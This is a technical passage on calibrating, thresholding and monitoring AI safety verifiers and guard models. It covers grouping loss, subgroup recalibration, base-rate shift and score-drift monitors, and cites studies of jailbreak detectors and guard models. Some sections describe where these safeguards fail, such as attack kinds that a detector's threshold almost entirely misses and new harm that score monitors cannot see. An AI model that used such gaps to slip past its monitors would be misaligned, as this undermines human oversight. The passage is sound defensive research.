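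Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, discuss a measure that covers all these cases, which is the largest improvement that any post-processing of the scores could bring under any proper loss. A proper loss, such as the Brier score, rewards reporting true probabilities. They show that even roughly estimating this measure is intractable with only black-box access to the predictions. The problem is much easier for an operator who knows the costs and is willing to group scores into bins.

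### When a new threshold is as good as recalibration

If the calibration curve never falls as the score rises, resetting the threshold removes all the calibration regret. The operator sets the threshold at the lowest score where the share of harmful items reaches $t^*$. Items at or above that score have $c(s) \ge t^*$ and items below it have $c(s) < t^*$, so the decisions are the same as after recalibration. For the invented verifier, this score is 0.8, and any threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.8 flags the same items. Resetting the threshold takes as many labels as recalibrating, because both require the calibration curve.

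The equivalence fails if the curve falls. Suppose 80 of the 410 items scored around 0.6 were harmful, but only 10 of the 200 scored around 0.8. The policy with the lowest loss would then flag the band at 0.6 and pass the band at 0.8, for a loss of 430 units across the two bands. No single threshold can do this. The best one, 0.5, flags both bands, for a loss of 520.

Some recalibration methods would not produce the lower-loss policy either. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the order of the scores, and isotonic regression would merge the two bands and flag both. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, can reverse the order. But an operator who sees a falling curve should first check whether it is noise from a small sample.

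### Two hidden subgroups

Suppose the hypothetical verifier's operator reads the items in two of the score bands and finds a distinct group of items in each. Of the 410 items scored around 0.6, 12 are requests written in a simple code, and 9 of these are harmful. Of the 200 items scored around 0.8, 120 are chemistry homework questions, and only 2 of these are harmful.

| Band | Subgroup | Items | Harmful | Share harmful | Cheaper decision |
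|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Coded requests | 12 | 9 | 75% | Flag |
| 0.6 | Everything else | 398 | 1 | 0.3% | Pass |
| 0.8 | Chemistry homework | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | Pass |
| 0.8 | Everything else | 80 | 48 | 60% | Flag |

With a threshold of 0.7, the system passes all 410 items in the band at 0.6, for a loss of 100 units. Flagging the 12 coded requests would cause 3 false alarms and leave one miss, for a loss of 13. In the band at 0.8, the system flags everything, for a loss of 150. Passing the homework questions would cause two misses, or 20 units, and leave 32 false alarms, for a loss of 52.

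The two changes reduce the cost by 87 and 98 units, bringing the whole system's total from 500 to 315. False alarms fall from 200 to 85 and misses from 30 to 23. No single threshold can achieve this, because it would have to flag some items that score 0.6 and pass others that score 0.8. If no further subgroups exist, the avoidable cost at the original threshold of 0.5 is 485 units, of which 300 is calibration regret and 185 is grouping regret. The other 315 units would remain even with a perfect model.

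### Bounds on the cost of grouping loss

The grouping loss at a score doesn't determine the grouping regret, because it measures only how much the true probabilities vary and not which side of $t^*$ they fall on. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore work out the smallest and largest regret that a given grouping loss could cause. Write $G$ for the grouping loss at a score and $c$ for the share of harmful items there. Then

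$$C\,\max(0,\; G - V) \;\le\; R_{\text{group}} \;\le\; \frac{C}{2}\left(\sqrt{G + (c-t^*)^2} - |c-t^*|\right)$$

$$V = \begin{cases} (1-c)(c-t^*) & \text{if } c \ge t^* \\ c\,(t^*-c) & \text{if } c < t^* \end{cases}$$

$V$ is the largest grouping loss that could occur without making any decision worse. For example, the 200 items in the band at 0.8 could have been 35 that were certainly harmful and 165 that each had a 1 in 11 chance of being harmful. About 50 would still be harmful, and the grouping loss would be 0.119, more than in the split above. But flagging would be at least as good as passing for every item, so knowing the true probabilities would not improve the decisions.

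For the two bands with subgroups, the bounds are:

| Band | Grouping loss | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.016 | 64 | 87 | 171 |
| 0.8 | 0.082 | 0 | 98 | 185 |

Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the midpoint of the bounds as their estimate. For the two bands together, that estimate is 210, and the actual regret is 185. The bounds are wide, and in the band at 0.8 they include a saving of zero.

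Grouping loss causes the most regret where the calibration curve is close to $t^*$. Suppose that half the items at some score have a probability 0.05 above the average and the other half 0.05 below it. If the average is 0.70, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.75, and flagging is right for both halves. If the average is 0.0909, the probabilities are about 0.04 and 0.14, which lie on either side of $t^*$, so any single decision for that score is wrong for half the items. The grouping loss is 0.0025 in both cases, but the regret is zero in the first and about 0.28 units per item in the second.

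When $c = t^*$, $V$ is zero, so any grouping loss causes some regret, and the upper bound on that regret reaches its maximum of $C\sqrt{G}/2$.

In the invented verifier's top band, 70.6% of items are harmful, which is well above $t^*$. Even if the band contained 120 plainly harmful items and 50 plainly benign ones, a perfect model would avoid only the 50 false alarms, or 0.29 units per item. The band at 0.8 has less than half as much grouping loss but a regret of 0.49 units per item. An operator looking for hidden subgroups should therefore start with the items near the threshold.

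### Estimating grouping loss from labels and embeddings

Nobody observes the true probability of an individual item, but an operator can observe the share of harmful items in a group. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this to estimate grouping loss. They take each item's embedding, the list of numbers that the model computes just before its final layer, and look for regions of similar embeddings in which the share of harmful items differs. The 2025 experiments apply the method as follows:

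1. Sort the labelled items by score into 15 bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, use half of the training items to fit a small decision tree, which splits the embeddings into at most five regions.
3. Measure the share of harmful items in each region on the other half.
4. Calculate how much these shares vary within each bin, and correct for the variation that small samples produce by chance.
5. Subtract the variation that comes from putting different scores in the same bin.

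The method needs separate halves because a tree can always find some region where harmful items happen to be common in the data used to fit it. The last step matters because a wide bin can add to the measured grouping loss even when the scores already separate the items in it. For example, if an operator put the invented verifier's top two bands into one bin, 25% of items would be harmful in one part and 70.6% in the other, which would add 0.052 to the measured grouping loss.

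The estimate is a lower bound on the grouping loss, because items in the same region can still differ. Suppose the tree puts the 12 coded requests in a region with 38 ordinary ones, so that 9 of the 50 items are harmful. The measured grouping loss in the band is then 0.003 instead of 0.016, and flagging the whole region would save 49 units instead of 87. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the tree didn't find the right regions.

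Bins of equal size also work poorly when harm is rare. With 10,000 labelled items, each of the 15 bins contains about 667. The invented verifier's top two bands contain only 370 items, so the top bin would also include about 297 of the items scored around 0.6. About 27% of the items in this bin would be harmful, so flagging the whole bin would look correct, as would passing everything in the next bin. At a threshold of 0.5, the estimated calibration regret would be zero, when it is really 300. An operator would need narrower bins near the threshold and enough labelled items to fill them.

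Labelling errors can look like grouping loss too. If labellers wrongly marked most questions about medication as harmful, the tree might separate those questions as a dangerous subgroup. Reading a sample of the items in each region is a quick way to catch these errors.

### Tests on hate-speech models

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their estimates on hate-speech detection, with six pretrained models and 14 datasets, some of which combine others. One model was built for Portuguese and another for Tamil, but at least some of the datasets are in English, so some pairings were poor matches. For each pairing they tried 11 values of $t^*$ from 0.01 to 0.99, each representing a different ratio of costs.

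They then compared the estimated regret with the gains from nine ways of improving the decisions. Five were recalibration methods, including isotonic regression and Platt scaling. The other four used the embeddings. One refitted the model's last layer, and two trained a new classifier (a random forest or boosted trees) on the embedding and the old score. The fourth, their own method GLAR, recalibrates the scores separately within each region.

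The results below give $r^2$, the share of the variation in the actual savings that the estimate accounts for.

| Saving to predict | Estimate | $r^2$ of the estimate | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression over raw scores | Calibration regret | 0.88 | ECE very weak |
| The four embedding methods over isotonic regression | Grouping regret | about 0.5 | ECE, Brier score and AUC at most 0.1 |
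| Refitting the last layer over raw scores | Sum of both | 0.83 | ECE, Brier score and AUC at most 0.2 |

ECE, AUC and the Brier score don't depend on the costs, so each has the same value at all 11 thresholds, while the possible saving changes with the threshold. The Brier score also includes irreducible loss, which no repair can remove.

The 0.88 is less useful to most operators than it looks, because Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied $t^*$ to the raw scores, as someone would who trusted them as probabilities. An operator who has already chosen the threshold on a labelled set has little calibration regret left and needs to decide whether to go beyond recalibration. For that decision, the figure is about 0.5, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7. This is far better than the alternatives but leaves a lot of room for error in any one case. The savings also tended to be larger than the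 estimates, as expected when the estimator finds only part of the grouping loss. The hundreds of data points aren't independent, since each pairing of model and dataset supplies 11 of them.

More elaborate recalibration didn't help, since isotonic regression saved more than the other four recalibration methods and was at least ten times as fast as any of them. Refitting the last layer and training a new classifier both saved more than isotonic regression, and GLAR saved less than either. The boosted trees needed about ten million times as much processor time as isotonic regression, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues consider a possible obstacle. But isotonic regression is extremely fast. If it took a millisecond, the boosted trees would take under three hours of processor time, which may well cost less than the labels.

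The possible savings also varied with the costs. On average, they were larger for $t^*$ between 0.05 and 0.95 and peaked around 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, $t^*$ is about 0.01, which is outside that range. Miscalibration was also less likely to cause regret when $t^*$ was close to the base rate.

The regret formulas apply to any binary classifier, including a safety verifier, but the correlations might not hold for verifiers. They were measured on small models whose last layer computes a weighted sum of the embedding, much like a simple probe. The method should therefore be easy to apply to probes, and to guard models whose activations the operator can read. It doesn't work for a judge whose interface returns only a verdict or a score. The experiments also didn't test retraining a whole guard model, since "fine-tuning" in the paper means refitting only the last layer.

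### Better calibration without better coverage

Further evidence that recalibration soon reaches its limit comes from a different problem, deciding when a surrogate model that takes less compute can replace the original model. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) trained a simple classifier, the gate, to predict from the input alone whether the surrogate would be accurate enough. The system sends an input to the surrogate if the gate's score is above a threshold, which they chose using about 300 labelled inputs so that, with 90% confidence, the surrogate would not be accurate enough for at most 20% of the inputs sent to it.

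The table gives average coverage, the share of inputs that go to the cheap model, across 35 datasets. It uses one definition of "accurate enough", under which about 74% of inputs were suitable for that model.

| Recalibration | ECE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Platt scaling | 18.4% | 44.6% |
| Beta calibration | 6.0% | 42.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.1% | 42.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.8% | 39.8% |

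Beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, cut ECE by two-thirds, but coverage fell slightly. Uddin and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the gate's ranking, which had a median AUC of only 0.58. Raising coverage would have required a better gate rather than better calibration.

This fits the theory, since a strictly increasing map can't change which groups of inputs a threshold can select. By that reasoning, coverage shouldn't have fallen either. Uddin and colleagues attribute the fall to the correction of overconfident scores for borderline inputs, but choosing the threshold again after recalibration should cancel that effect. Perhaps some of the fitted maps weren't strictly increasing, since isotonic regression often produces maps that aren't. Under a stricter definition of "accurate enough", beta calibration and temperature scaling left average coverage unchanged.

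The inputs were mostly settings for training machine-learning models, not text, and the gate was a simple weighted sum of them. The numbers therefore don't transfer to safety verifiers, but the reason for the result applies to any verifier whose threshold comes from a labelled set.

### Recalibrating by subgroup

An operator who knows of subgroups like the coded requests and the homework questions can use them without retraining the verifier. Subgroup recalibration leaves the model unchanged but corrects the scores separately for each subgroup. Two items with the same original score can then get different corrected scores, so the ranking can improve, which ordinary recalibration can't achieve.

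Grouping Loss Adaptive Recalibration (GLAR) does this with the regions from the grouping-loss estimate. It replaces each item's score with the observed share of items in the same bin and region that are harmful. In the example, the 12 coded requests would get a new score of 0.75, and the 398 other items in their band would get 0.003. The homework questions would get 0.017, and the remaining 80 items would get 0.60. A threshold of 0.091 on the new scores gives the cost of 315. Giving each region its own threshold can produce the same decisions without changing the scores.

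If the shares are exact, GLAR's decisions are never worse than those from ordinary recalibration, and finer regions never make them worse. But when labels are limited, decisions eventually get worse as regions get finer, because each share depends on only a few items. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore correct a bin by region only if its estimated grouping regret exceeds a set minimum, and otherwise use isotonic regression. GLAR requires almost no further computation if the operator has already estimated the regret.

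A more general goal is multicalibration, which means that the scores match observed frequencies within each of many groups, which may overlap. Suppose that $h(X)$ is 1 for items in a given group and 0 for others, and that $g(s)$ is 1 for scores in a given interval and 0 for others. With an allowed error of $\alpha$, multicalibration requires that

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,h(X)\,g(s)\,(Y - s)\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

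for every group and every interval.

A simple check on one group compares the number of harmful items with the sum of the recalibrated scores. The 12 coded requests each have a recalibrated score of 0.0244, so the scores predict 0.3 harmful items, but 9 are harmful. That gap is about 16 times the standard deviation expected by chance. For the homework questions, the scores predict 30 harmful items and 2 are harmful, a gap of about 6 standard deviations. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure that takes the largest gap over all groups and score intervals.

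Most multicalibration methods require the operator to list the groups in advance. Meta's MCGrad requires only a list of features, such as a user's country or age. It fits a set of decision trees that use the features and the current score to predict a correction to the logit. These corrections change the items' scores, and new errors may appear at the new scores, so MCGrad repeats the process with the corrected scores. It stops before the round that would increase log loss on held-out data. If the first round would increase it, MCGrad keeps the original scores.

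MCGrad also has a safeguard for when harm is rare. A small sample of items with very low scores may contain no harmful ones, and the trees could then push those scores almost to zero. MCGrad prevents this by requiring a minimum total of $s(1-s)$ in each group that a tree creates. A thousand items with a score of 0.001 contribute about as much to this total as four items with a score of 0.5.

Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of its production models. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In a separate set of more than 120 models, it improved ECE for 86.0% and log loss for 88.7%. It also improved the area under the precision-recall curve for 76.7%, which shows that the ranking changed. It didn't improve that area for the other 23.3%, so an operator still has to check the result on held-out labels. Tax and colleagues mention content moderation as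 a field where calibration matters, but the overall figures aren't specific to safety models.

Features such as a prompt's language, its length or the product it came from are available even when embeddings aren't, so subgroup recalibration is possible for a verifier that returns only a score. But it can use only the differences those features capture. If the coded requests don't differ from other text in language or length, the trees can't separate them, and the operator would need a feature that detects the code. A large set of trees that takes the full embedding as input is itself a trained classifier, so an operator who fits one is in effect retraining.

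A small subgroup doesn't always need many labels. With 9 harmful items out of 12, the 95% interval for the share of coded requests that are harmful is about 47% to 91%. For the homework questions, it is 0.5% to 5.9%. Neither interval contains $t^*$, so the labels support both decisions, as long as the operator didn't choose the subgroups by searching the same items for differences. If the operator did, new examples are needed to confirm the differences. A random sample of 10,000 items would contain only about 12 more coded requests with middling scores, but the operator can search unlabelled traffic for them and label only the matches.

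## What changes after deployment and how to recognise it

When operators reset a threshold or recalibrate scores, they fit them to one sample of traffic, labelled under one policy. Both the traffic and the policy can change afterwards. Four kinds of change affect the error rates differently and need different repairs.

| Change | False-positive rate | Recall | AUC | Share of harmful items at each score | Usual repair |
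|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm becomes more or less common | Same | Same | Same | Rises or falls at every score | Correct the scores or move the threshold |
| Benign traffic changes | Changes | Same | Often similar | Changes where the new benign items score | Reset the threshold |
| A new kind of harm scores like benign text | Same | Falls | Falls | Rises at low scores | Retrain |
| The policy changes | Can change | Can change | Can change | Changes where the relabelled items score | Relabel, then reset or retrain |

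### When harm becomes more or less common

If the traffic contains more or fewer harmful items of the same kinds, precision changes, and so does the threshold that best balances misses against false alarms. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, because recall depends only on harmful items and the false-positive rate only on benign ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the invented verifier has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2.0% in every row below. The last column assumes that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

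| Base rate | Precision at 0.7 | Harmful share, band at 0.6 | Harmful share, band at 0.8 | Cheapest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 0.6% | 7.6% | 0.9 |
| 2% | 46% | 2.4% | 25% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 82% | 12% | 64% | 0.5 |

Leaving the threshold at 0.7 would result in a loss of 278 units per 10,000 items instead of 251 at the lowest base rate, and 1,684 instead of 1,551 at the highest. An operator with a false-positive budget wouldn't have to move the threshold.

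Scores that serve as probabilities do need a correction. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an item is harmful are the odds of harm in the traffic as a whole, multiplied by how much likelier the item is among harmful traffic than among benign:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(x\mid \text{harmful})}{P(x\mid \text{benign})}$$

If only the base rate changes, the last factor stays the same. The operator can therefore correct every score by adding one number to its logit:

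$$\text{logit}(s') = \text{logit}(s) + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

A score of 0.8 from a verifier calibrated on a balanced set means odds of 4 to 1 that the item is harmful. The overall odds in that set are 1 to 1. If 2% of live traffic is harmful, the overall odds are 1 to 49, so the corrected odds for the item are 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%. For an operator who counts a miss as ten false alarms, the threshold for flagging is a corrected score of 0.091, so this item isn't worth flagging. That threshold is equivalent to 0.83 on the original scores.

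The correction is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a shift calculated from the old and new base rates. It requires scores that were calibrated at the old base rate, and it doesn't change their ranking.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The correction requires the new base rate, which an operator can sometimes infer from the verifier's own output. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe two established methods. One uses the error rates that the verifier had on the old labelled set. If $\phi$ is the share of live traffic that the verifier now flags, $r$ its recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

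$$\hat\pi = \frac{\phi - f}{r - f}$$

This is the formula for correcting a labeller's errors, applied to the verifier instead. At a threshold of 0.7, the invented verifier normally flags 3.7% of traffic. If that share rose to 10.3%, the estimated base rate would be 10%.

The other method, expectation maximisation (EM), uses the scores themselves. It starts from the old base rate and alternates between two steps:

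1. Correct each score $s_i$ for the current estimate $\pi$:

$$q_i = \frac{\dfrac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,s_i}{\dfrac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,s_i + \dfrac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(1-s_i)}$$

2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate of $\pi$.

With the invented verifier's recalibrated scores and a true base rate of 10%, EM's successive estimates are 5.8%, 8.5% and 9.5%, and they then settle at 10%. EM depends heavily on calibration. The verifier's raw scores are all above 2%, so if EM used them, every item would count as evidence that harm had increased, and the estimate would climb to 100% even if the traffic hadn't changed.

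Zhang and colleagues propose a third method, LEIP, which doesn't need calibration to be as exact. It starts with the mix of labels among the classifier's most confident predictions, then works through the less confident ones and updates the estimate after each. LEIP beat EM on two datasets of small images. It is uncertain how well LEIP works when one class makes up only 2% of the traffic.

All three methods assume that new harmful items resemble the old harmful ones and that new benign items resemble the old benign ones. That assumption is doubtful when an operator most wants an estimate. A sudden rise in harmful items may well come from a single campaign, and the verifier could catch that campaign's prompts much more or much less often than its usual 85%.

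### When benign traffic changes

Suppose schools start using the product, and this adds 200 harmless homework questions scoring around 0.8 to every 10,000 items. At a threshold of 0.7, the hypothetical verifier's false-positive rate doubles to 4.0%, while its recall stays at 85%. AUC falls only slightly, from 0.961 to 0.956, because the homework questions still score below most harmful items.

An operator who didn't know about the schools could easily apply the formula above to the new flag rate of 5.6% and estimate a base rate of 4.3%. They would then conclude that precision had risen to about 65%, when it has fallen to 30%. Labelling a few dozen of the flagged items would expose the mistake.

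The operator can bring the false-positive rate on the new traffic back to 2% by raising the threshold to 0.9, but recall there is only 60%. If the operator instead sets the threshold by weighing the harm of false positives against the harm of missed items, the threshold can stay at 0.7, because 12.5% of the items scored around 0.8 are still harmful.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of change in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested five detectors on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024. Four of the detectors look for jailbreaks in the model's activations or gradients, and the fifth is a simple test for unusual text. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to two sets of prompts from real users. On each set, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. For one detector,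 MTK, it was between 11.6% and 27.2% on the ToxicChat prompts.

Sampling error doesn't explain most of these results. With 200 prompts, a threshold meant to give a 5% rate could plausibly give up to about 9%, and most of the rates were higher than that. MTK also did better with a threshold from an equally small sample of real prompts. The curated instructions had lower scores than real prompts. Another problem for MTK and a linear probe was that their own benign reference examples included instructions from the same collection.

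Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the higher thresholds caught fewer attacks. The linear probe's average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The 95% recall had required a false-positive rate of about 20%.

MTK missed almost all attacks of some kinds, even though it ranked them above most benign prompts. On Llama 3, it had an AUC of 0.918 for one kind but caught only 0.2% of it. An AUC of 0.918 means that, on average, 8.2% of benign prompts score above an attack. If nearly all the attacks score just below the top 8% of benign prompts, a threshold that allows 5% false positives misses nearly all of them. On Llama 2, MTK's recall for the same kind rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator who resets a threshold should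 therefore measure recall separately for each kind of harm, because average recall can hide a miss this large.

### How far ranking transfers

A threshold can fail on new material even when the verifier still ranks cases well. The audit of compliance detectors by Sadhu and colleagues gives some evidence of how often this happens. They tested four guard models on cases from 20 regulatory domains outside the guards' safety training. At their shipped thresholds, the guards caught only 8% to 22% of violations. The researchers then reset each guard's threshold using ten labelled pairs.

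| Guard model | AUC | F1, shipped threshold | F1, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.656 |

All four improved, but the cases come in pairs, one violating and one compliant, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67. Only Qwen3Guard and WildGuard beat that. The other two models' rankings had not transferred well enough for a new threshold to make them useful.

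Sadhu and colleagues also tested transfer with a simple probe of their own. They fitted it on ten of eleven collections of safety and compliance text and tested it on the eleventh, repeating this for each collection. The average AUC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the probe was fitted and tested on the same collection. Ranking transferred between related tasks but not between safety and compliance. When they withheld all the safety collections or all the compliance ones, AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance.

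They report that using a single threshold for all domains raised the false-positive rate at 95% recall to between 77% and 94%, and conclude that the probe transfers but its threshold doesn't. The probe's ranking is probably also part of the cause. If the scores of each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.728 implies a false-positive rate of about 78% at 95% recall, even with the threshold set on the test domain.

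### When a new kind of harm appears

The hardest change to notice is a new kind of harm that the verifier can't distinguish from benign text. Suppose 100 new harmful items are added to every 10,000, and their scores have the same distribution as those of benign items. At a threshold of 0.7, the hypothetical verifier catches two of them. Overall recall falls from 85% to 57%, and AUC from 0.96 to 0.81.

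The change is almost invisible from the outside. The false-positive rate is still 2.0%, the verifier still flags 3.7% of traffic, and the formula for the base rate still gives 2%, although the true rate is now 3%. Reviewing flagged items wouldn't reveal it either, because nearly all the new harm is among the items that the system passes. The operator would have to label a random sample of passed items. In a sample of 1,000, the expected number of harmful items rises from 3 to 13.

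Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 is a poor remedy because it would raise recall only from 57% to 62% and triple the false-positive rate to 6.1%. Recalibration could make the scores match the observed rates again by raising the lowest score from 0.1% to 1.1%, but only retraining or a new source of information would let the verifier identify the new items.

The linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had this fault. On Llama 3, its AUC averaged 0.938 over the twelve kinds of jailbreak but was only 0.586 for the kind on which MTK's AUC was 0.918. The probe's training data contained no examples of that kind. A looser false-positive limit might let MTK catch those attacks, but it would help the probe very little.

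### When the policy changes

A new policy changes which items count as harmful without changing the items. Suppose that 60 of the 120 harmful items in the invented verifier's top band are questions about picking locks, and a new policy allows them. The verifier gives every item the same score as before and flags the same 370 items. But 260 of those are now benign, up from 200, and the harmful share of the top band falls from 71% to 35%. Monitoring inputs or scores could not detect this, because neither has changed.

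The operator usually knows when the policy has changed. The old labels are then out of date wherever the two policies disagree, so the first step is to relabel those items. If the new policy is only stricter or looser about severity, and the scores track severity, a new threshold may be enough. A new threshold isn't enough in the lock-picking example, because the permitted questions have the same scores as items that are still forbidden. The policy can also change in effect, less visibly, when reviewers gradually start to read it differently. The operator can check for this by having them relabel some old items.

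Some verifiers receive the policy as text, so editing the text may be a simpler repair, but it works only if the verifier takes the text into account. Sadhu and colleagues tested Latent Policy Guard, which is designed to do so, by replacing the rule that a case violated with a version that permitted the same conduct. The guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it correctly located the relevant rule in the policy 91% to 95% of the time.

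A stricter test combined two opposite rules with two scenarios, so that the answer could not be determined from the rule or the scenario alone. Latent Policy Guard had an AUC of 0.535. A general-purpose model did no better when it had to answer in a single token, at 0.507, but reached 0.849 when it could reason step by step before answering. The result with reasoning comes from a single prompt and 40 of the 200 sets of cases. Before relying on an edited policy, an operator can run a similar check by scoring the same items under the old and new texts and counting how many of the verdicts that should change actually do.

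### Monitoring the scores

Labels take time to collect, so operators also want a warning that needs none. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. It keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed set of reference scores. If $\hat F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$, the statistic is the largest gap between the two sets:

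$$D = \sup_x \bigl|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(x) - \hat F_{\text{reference}}(x)\bigr|$$

To choose the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams of ordinary prompts, noted the highest value of $D$ in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

Leong tested four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on five kinds of changed traffic in 800 runs. Every run raised an alarm, but 106 alarms were invalid, either because they came before the change or because a matching stream with no change also raised one. The remaining 86.8% were valid detections. With a window of 100, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. The test was easy because the traffic switched from entirely benign to mostly harmful prompts.

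A smaller change is much harder to detect. If the base rate in the invented verifier's traffic rose from 2% to 10%, the largest gap would be only about 0.07. In a window of 100 scores, the share in the bottom band alone is off by that much by chance about one time in twenty. Counting flags would be more sensitive, since flags would rise from about 37 to 103 per 1,000 items.

Charts that accumulate evidence over time also help detect small, lasting changes. The best known is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up how far each observation exceeds its usual level and resets to zero when the total would become negative. In a simulation by Leong, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of the traffic came from the new source. CUSUM reached that rate at 4%, though it needed about 930 prompts to raise an alarm. At 12%, CUSUM needed 88 prompts and the KS monitor needed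 1,421.

Another option is a scan martingale, which works like a series of bets that the traffic has changed. Each new score gets a p-value $p_t$, which is small if the score is unusual for the reference set, and the stake $W$ grows or shrinks accordingly:

$$\log W_t = \log W_{t-1} + \log\kappa + (\kappa-1)\log p_t$$

Leong sets $\kappa=0.3$, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by about 7.5 and a p-value of 0.5 halves it. The scan martingale keeps 50 such bets running, each started at a different time, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 1,000 times its starting value. This takes at least four p-values of 0.01 in a row. With these settings, it gave false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary streams for all four classifiers, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS monitor. However, it was less sensitive than the KS monitor for the larger guards. When 20% of traffic came from the new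 source, the scan martingale detected the change in 13% of Llama Guard streams and the KS monitor in 97%.

The reference scores have to come from realistic traffic, just as the benign examples for a threshold do. When Leong built a benign stream from five sources, including code and creative writing, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Operators who ignore frequent false alarms may miss a real alarm, so they should set the alarm level using the full mix of their own traffic.

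Leong also tried to adapt the verifier automatically after an alarm. The method gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic, then recalculates the cut-offs for deciding and abstaining. It measures resemblance by training a second classifier to tell old text from new by its embedding. For three of the four classifiers, this second classifier separated old from new perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the cut-offs barely moved.

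The failure isn't visible in the output. The effective sample size was at its maximum of 300, which is normally a good sign, but here it meant that the weights were all equal. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before computing the weights helped. On one set of jailbreaks, the share of cases where Llama Guard's output included the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. But the old examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the test provides little evidence about adapting to a change within benign traffic.

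A score monitor detects a change in scores, but accuracy can fall without one. The monitor would miss the new harm in the example above for this reason. Scores can also change without a loss of accuracy. After an alarm, the operator still needs a labelled sample to find out which change has occurred.

### Monitoring calibration with labels

An operator who labels a steady trickle of traffic can monitor the calibration curve directly. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt the CUSUM chart for this purpose. The operator first chooses a kind of miscalibration that would matter, using a map with two parameters:

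$$g(p;\delta,\gamma)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

This is Platt scaling with slope $\gamma$ and shift $\ln\delta$. Setting $\delta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ doubles the odds of harm at every score. A change in the base rate has the same form. For example, a rise from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by 5.4.

Each labelled item then adds to the chart the logarithm of how much likelier its label is under the miscalibrated scores than under the calibrated ones:

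$$W_t = \ln\frac{P(y_t \mid g(p_t;\delta,\gamma))}{P(y_t \mid p_t)}, \qquad S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t)$$

For an item with a calibrated score of 0.25, doubling the odds of harm would make the probability 0.4. The chart rises by ln(0.4/0.25), or 0.47, if the item turns out to be harmful, and falls by 0.22 if it is benign. As long as a quarter of such items are harmful, the falls outweigh the rises and the chart stays near zero, but it climbs if the share grows to 40%.

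The computer sets the chart's alarm limit by simulation. At each step, it draws thousands of labels from the predicted probabilities and updates a separate simulated chart for each. It sets the limit so that only a small share of these charts, such as 0.5%, cross it, then drops those and continues with the rest. A share of 0.5% should give one false alarm per 200 steps on average. In simulations by Franck and colleagues, the chart gave a false alarm after 205 to 234 steps on average when the scores were calibrated. When the odds or the slope had doubled or halved, it signalled after 14 to 43 steps on average.

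Safety verifiers would need many more labels than that. The simulated scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas most benign traffic scores close to zero, where a label carries little information. For detecting a doubling of the odds, the average label from the invented verifier's traffic provides about one-fourteenth as much information as one from the simulation. The operator can get more information per label by labelling more of the high-scoring items. This doesn't bias the chart, because it compares each label with that item's own score. But without some labels from low-scoring items, the chart can't detect a new kind of harm among them.

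Franck and colleagues demonstrated the chart on images of vehicles and animals, so its value for text is untested. When the chart signals, they suggest recalibrating on recent data, but they think it is probably better to find out what has changed first. For a safety verifier, if harm becomes more common at every score, that suggests a new base rate, while an increase only at low scores suggests harm that the verifier doesn't recognise.

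### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

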